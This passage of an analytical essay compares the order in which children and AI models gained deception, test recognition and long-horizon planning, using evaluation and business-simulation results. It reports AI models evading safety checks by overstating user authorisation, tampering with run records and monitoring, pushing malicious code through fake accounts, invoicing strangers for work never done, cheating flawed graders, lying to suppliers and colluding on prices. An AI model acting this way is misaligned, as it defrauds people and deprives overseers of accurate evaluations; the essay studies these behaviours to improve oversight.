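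Test recognition can evidently distort results in either direction. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it recognized a test, while Mythos 5 used the idea of a test to excuse an attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the reruns, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

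The behaviour is rare in ordinary work, which gives the cleanest evidence. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In each case it was trying to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-running strategic deception. Even a rate of 0.01% would produce many cases in a system with millions of users, and the count excludes any cases the monitoring missed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, though their reasoning about it stayed readable.

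### How the three views did

Children and language models acquired the parts of deception in the same order:

| Part | Children | Early evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Saying something false for a purpose | 2 to 2½ years | 2017 in small bargaining networks, 2023 in GPT-4 |
| Working out a false belief | About 4 years | 2022 to 2023, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| Keeping a lie consistent | 6 to 7 years, for about half | 2023 in GPT-4, 2024 in o1 |
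| Recognising a test | No standard age | 2024 to 2025 |

Three skills would appear in this order by chance one time in six, and researchers may have looked for them in the same order. Still, the order doesn't resemble an inversion, and neither does the comparison with mathematics, because GPT-4 was misleading fictional burglars about a year before any AI system reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

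The evolutionary view was right that written deception would come early, but its suggestion that live manipulation would come much later is untested. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards on influence campaigns, the model scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. But the targets were simulated and the test was saturated, so Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The primate evidence is a problem for the view, since apes were tracking what their rivals could see millions of years ago and GPT-4 passed written tests of belief in 2023. A defender can answer that reading a story about what someone believes is a much newer skill than watching a rival. Models' difficulty in working out what other people can see is consistent with that answer.

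The training view is most useful for predicting when deception would appear. It implied that written deception would come early because examples of lying are plentiful, and the bargaining networks of 2017 show that training a network to raise a score can produce deception without any examples of it. The view is much less useful for predicting how often a model will deceive, because the same kind of training can reward a misleading answer in one exercise and penalise it in another. Which effect dominates depends on what each company chooses to score.

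The selection view does not explain why the ability came early, but its advocates were right to warn about memorable cases. The fake accounts got far more attention than the thousands of completions in which nothing happened. Advocates should ask for rates from ordinary use, while recognizing that detection is incomplete. AISI describes its counts of cheating in evaluations as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

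## Long-horizon planning and the order in which skills appeared

People are slow to become good planners. In 2011 the psychologists Dustin Albert and Laurence Steinberg gave 890 people aged 10 to 30 the Tower of London, a puzzle best solved by working out a sequence of moves before making the first one. People reached adult level on the easier problems by 17 but kept improving on the hardest ones into their early twenties. The ability to run a project for weeks presumably matures even later, since it also takes experience. If whatever is hard for people were easy for machines, machines should have learned to run long projects early, well before they could tell a lie or pick up a cup.

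That prediction fails for long projects as a whole, although it is roughly right about writing the plan.

### What a long plan requires

A long project requires planning, tracking changes, recovering from errors and holding to a goal. These are separate abilities, and a failure in any one of them can ruin the project. Someone organising a conference, for example, has to put the steps in a workable order, notice in week three that the venue has changed its terms, repair the damage after sending speakers the wrong date, and still be working towards the same conference in week ten.

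Machines could draw up plans early on. Around 1970, STRIPS planned for the robot Shakey in a small world with hand-written rules, and language models have written respectable project plans since about 2023. The other three abilities are harder to test because the test has to last long enough for something to go wrong.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the project. It then completes a project of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step project about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the same project about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step project only about 37% of the time.

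Agents complete long tasks much more often if they can recover from errors. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those errors leaves lasting damage on only 0.1% of steps, so it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would do equally well.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's software tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of finishing a task is then

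P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

The model predicts that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

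People fitted the model badly from the start. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's essay puts the prediction at 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than the essay suggests.)

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that adds one more number, k:

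P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a two-hour horizon in every case, the difference looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 87% | 77% | 68% |
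| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The parameter k is only loosely related to error recovery. An agent that always repairs the same share of its mistakes has a lower failure rate and a longer half-life, but the rate is still constant. Recovery makes the failure rate fall over the course of a task only if repairs become more likely as the work goes on, perhaps because the agent has learned how the system behaves or has written tests for it.

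A mixture of easy and hard tasks also bends the curve, even if the agent never recovers from errors. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the rest. Overall, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours and 25% of the time on eight-hour tasks, compared with 10% on eight-hour tasks if its overall hourly failure rate were constant. This probably explains a good part of the result for AI, because Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail. Mixing people of different ability could similarly lower k for people, so the gap between 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people isn't firm evidence that people recover better.

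As models improved, k hardly changed, which means their failure rate fell by about the same factor at every stage of a task. Ord warns that the data can't show how agents behave at very high reliability. METR's curve and the curve with parameter k fit the data about equally well, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the curve with k.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

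Software tasks rarely last more than a day or so of human time, so researchers have tried simulated businesses instead. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) had language models run a vending machine. The models ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee, all simple tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. In others, it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The breakdowns didn't cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

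These are failures of tracking and recovery, and none of the jobs required a clever plan.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If any mistake were fatal, a model could make no more than one mistake in about 28,000 messages to have a 90% chance of surviving 3,000. Models make more mistakes than that and keep trading, so the simple arithmetic of compounding errors doesn't describe this kind of work.

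The scores below are average bank balances at the end of the year. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (mid-November 2026), a Chinese report, and the others come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The last column compares each balance with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy would earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

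| Model | Balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | under 0.1% |

Even the best model makes only about a quarter of the $63,000 estimated for a human. The comparison is rough, because that figure is a calculation of what good play could earn, and no people were tested on the simulated year to produce it. An ordinary shopkeeper might well earn less.

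Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse, and find good prices by haggling or changing suppliers. The strongest models now seem to stay on task for the full year, and much of their advantage over weaker ones is business skill. The strongest models' steadiness may come partly from the software, whose second version has better tools for notes and reminders.

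Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on the full leaderboard. It recognised the simulation and remembered details from the original paper, such as that every product has a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score, because the model also haggled weakly and had trouble remembering things. The score is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of planning.

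### Real shops and real customers

Agents have done much worse with real money. In 2025 Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The model evidently had trouble sticking to the goal of making a profit, at least with mischievous customers.

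Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a less supervised trial in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that providers blocked it, so it switched to sending strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. In a narrow sense the switch was a good recovery from a setback, but it also shows that this ability can be harmful.

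The most recent trial began on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the result for each business:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
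| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. Fable 5.2 was the only model that sold steadily, mainly funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but it spent heavily on advertising.

None of this is strong evidence about planning over weeks. Few new businesses run by people would turn a profit in their first three days either, and nobody ran a human team for comparison. Of the visitors who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business, which is a smaller gap than the headline result suggests.

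### Zork and other long games

*Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested models on Zork, a 1977 text adventure. The player reads a description of a place and types commands such as "go north". Points come mostly from finding treasures and bringing them back to a trophy case. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini played 40 games of up to 500 moves each. Half the games began with a bare instruction to play and half with detailed advice from the original manual.

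The models averaged less than 10% of the 350 available points, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75. Neither the manual nor extra reasoning made a noticeable difference, though with five games per setting, only a large effect would have been detectable.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT kept going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. Claude dropped its lantern to mark a path through a maze and later walked into a dark area without a light. In another game, Claude put down its treasures to climb a chimney, reached the trophy case with nothing to put in it, and went back through a trap door that locked behind it. Each stated plan sounded sensible, but the model failed to track what it was carrying or what had already happened.

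Gerrits doesn't report human scores for comparison. The instructions to the models describe Zork as a tough game, and a newcomer might also score poorly in 500 moves, though they probably wouldn't reopen the mailbox as the models did. The Zork scores may also no longer hold, because the models date from around the start of 2026. Later that year, scores on ARC-AGI-3, another set of games that requires exploration, rose from under 1% to 99.9% once a model could keep its own memory between moves.

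Models have finished at least one longer game, *Pokémon Blue*, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed in May 2025 after hundreds of hours of play. An independent developer's software supplied map information and other help. A player who loses a battle can try again, so the game requires much less reliability than its length suggests.

### Dates for each skill

The dates below are the earliest for which there is reasonably good evidence:

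| Skill | First reliable demonstration | Evidence | Case for another date |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements for a purpose | 2023 | GPT-4 misled a fictional burglar 99% of the time | 2017, if small bargaining networks count |
| Recognising a test | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from ordinary use, against 0.92 for people | November 2026, if recognition has to change behaviour |
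| Hour-long software tasks | Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 59 minutes | About a year later, at 80% reliability |
| Day-long software tasks | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours | Not shown yet, at 80% reliability |
| Handling objects | By February 2026, at fixed stations | A robot folded napkins for 24 hours with 99.4% success | 1961 for factory arms, not yet for housework |
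| Projects lasting weeks | Not yet | METR's judgement of Claude Mythos 5 | 2026, if simulated businesses or research mathematics count |

The rows don't use the same standard of reliability. The napkin robot and the burglar story are at about 99%, while a time horizon requires success only half the time. At 99%, neither software row would have a date. At 80%, even the one-hour mark had not been reached in August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts GPT-5's horizon at 25 minutes. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour usually has a 50% horizon of about five hours, which Claude Opus 4.5 reached that November. But Ord notes that this model did unusually well at 50% and only about average at 80%, so the start of 2026 is a safer guess for when the 80% horizon reached an hour.

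The day-long row is also open to dispute because METR has so few tasks of that length. How METR scores cheating matters less here, because eWeek (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still reaches 11.3 hours, longer than a working day, when cheating counts as failure.

The later date for test recognition comes from peralice, who considers Fable 5.2 the first model to cheat much less when told that it is being tested. The 2025 date may be too late, because that is when researchers first ran a proper comparison with people, and an earlier model might have passed.

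Of all the skills, object handling has the date that depends most on how the skill is defined. The robot arm Unimate worked in a General Motors plant from 1961, but it repeated fixed movements and couldn't see what it was lifting. Moravec meant robots that perceive what they handle, which excludes Unimate.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In its November summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found that the model had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

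AI has already solved mathematical problems that occupied specialists for years, but this doesn't necessarily show that it can carry out long projects. Most of OpenAI's results took only $100 to $1,000 of computing each, which suggests a fairly short search for a proof rather than months of keeping a project on course. The time people spend on a problem can be a very poor measure of what a machine has to do to solve it.

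### Comparing the dates with the three views

People learn these skills in roughly this order: handling objects, lying, hour-long expert tasks, day-long expert tasks and projects lasting weeks. This list leaves out test recognition because there is no standard age at which children learn it. Machines learned to lie first, then did hour-long and day-long software tasks, then handled objects, and can't yet manage the long projects. The rank correlation between the two orders is +0.40. If handling objects means housework, which robots also can't yet do reliably, the correlation falls to about +0.2.

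Five skills are far too few for a reliable correlation, and three of the five had to come in that order, since no agent could do day-long tasks reliably before hour-long ones. Still, there is no sign that machines generally acquired skills in the reverse of the human order. The only skill far out of order is handling objects, which people learn first and machines learned late.

The evolutionary view is right about that skill. It also suggested that AI would write good long plans before it could carry them out, and the failures in Zork and the first Vending-Bench fit this well. But the view could have explained the opposite result almost as easily, because managing a company for months is new in evolutionary terms and so should be easy for machines.

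The training view led to the same forecast about plans, based on the supply of examples and feedback, but it does better on two other points. First, models learned early to recognise tests, and at least one had read the paper describing the test it was taking. Evolution gives no obvious reason to expect this skill to appear early. Second, the training view explains why agents have progressed faster in simulated businesses than in real ones. A simulated year ends with an exact score and is cheap to repeat, at about $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol. The second point is weaker because it isn't public whether any company trains models on such simulations.

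The selection view doesn't predict these dates, but it is a reason to be careful with the table. The table includes these skills because they matter for oversight, and they aren't a representative sample. The blue blazer and the fake invoices are the kind of incidents that people remember. The vending scores are better evidence than either incident because they average over whole runs, including uneventful ones.

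### What overseers should measure

How hard people find a skill is a poor guide to whether AI will acquire it next. An overseer who expected AI to develop in the same order as a person might have waited for robots to handle objects reliably before testing whether models lie, and would have started those tests more than two years late. One who expected the reverse order would have prepared for AI project managers first, which would have been too early. It is safer to measure each skill separately and to start before anyone expects the skill to appear.

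The parts of planning also need separate tests because they matter in different ways. An agent that writes excellent plans but loses track of them after a few hours is unlikely to sustain a deception for weeks by itself. Several agents working together might sustain one for longer. METR's August 2026 investigation of agents in an OpenAI evaluation, partly reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes coordination that lasted several days.

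A model's ability to recognize tests can distort its results on them. Fable 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested may have lowered its vending score, so an overseer who saw only the score could underrate its planning. Honesty tests can instead make a model look better than it is. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the scenarios that peralice and colleagues built to tempt models, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose scoring program happened to be flawed. Overseers therefore need to measure test recognition alongside every other skill, and to include some tasks that nobody designed to test honesty.

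Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest tasks and said it would need to develop more. This is a particular problem for long projects, because each new task takes weeks to build and someone has to spend weeks measuring how long it takes a person.

### The argument from general ability

A sceptic can reply that measuring each skill separately is unnecessary, because general ability raises them all together. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single index. Andon Labs finds that the record score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, very close to a straight line. Records can only go up, however, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. On this argument, an overseer could watch one index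 and expect lying, planning and test recognition to improve with it.

Different skills partly depend on one general ability, but they can still appear years apart. Suppose that one general ability drives every skill and grows by one unit a year, and that lying becomes reliable at level 1, day-long tasks at level 4 and month-long projects at level 6. The three skills would improve together but become reliable up to five years apart. An index of general ability would measure how fast models were improving, but finding the level at which each skill becomes reliable would take a separate test for each.

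A single index also misses a good deal at any given time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Newer models also don't always outperform older ones in the same family. For example, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 in the vending simulation.

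Models differ even more in their inclination to lie or collude than in their ability. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or invented the number on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied to its suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol, which earned nearly as much, did. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, though it still lied to suppliers about what it had paid elsewhere.
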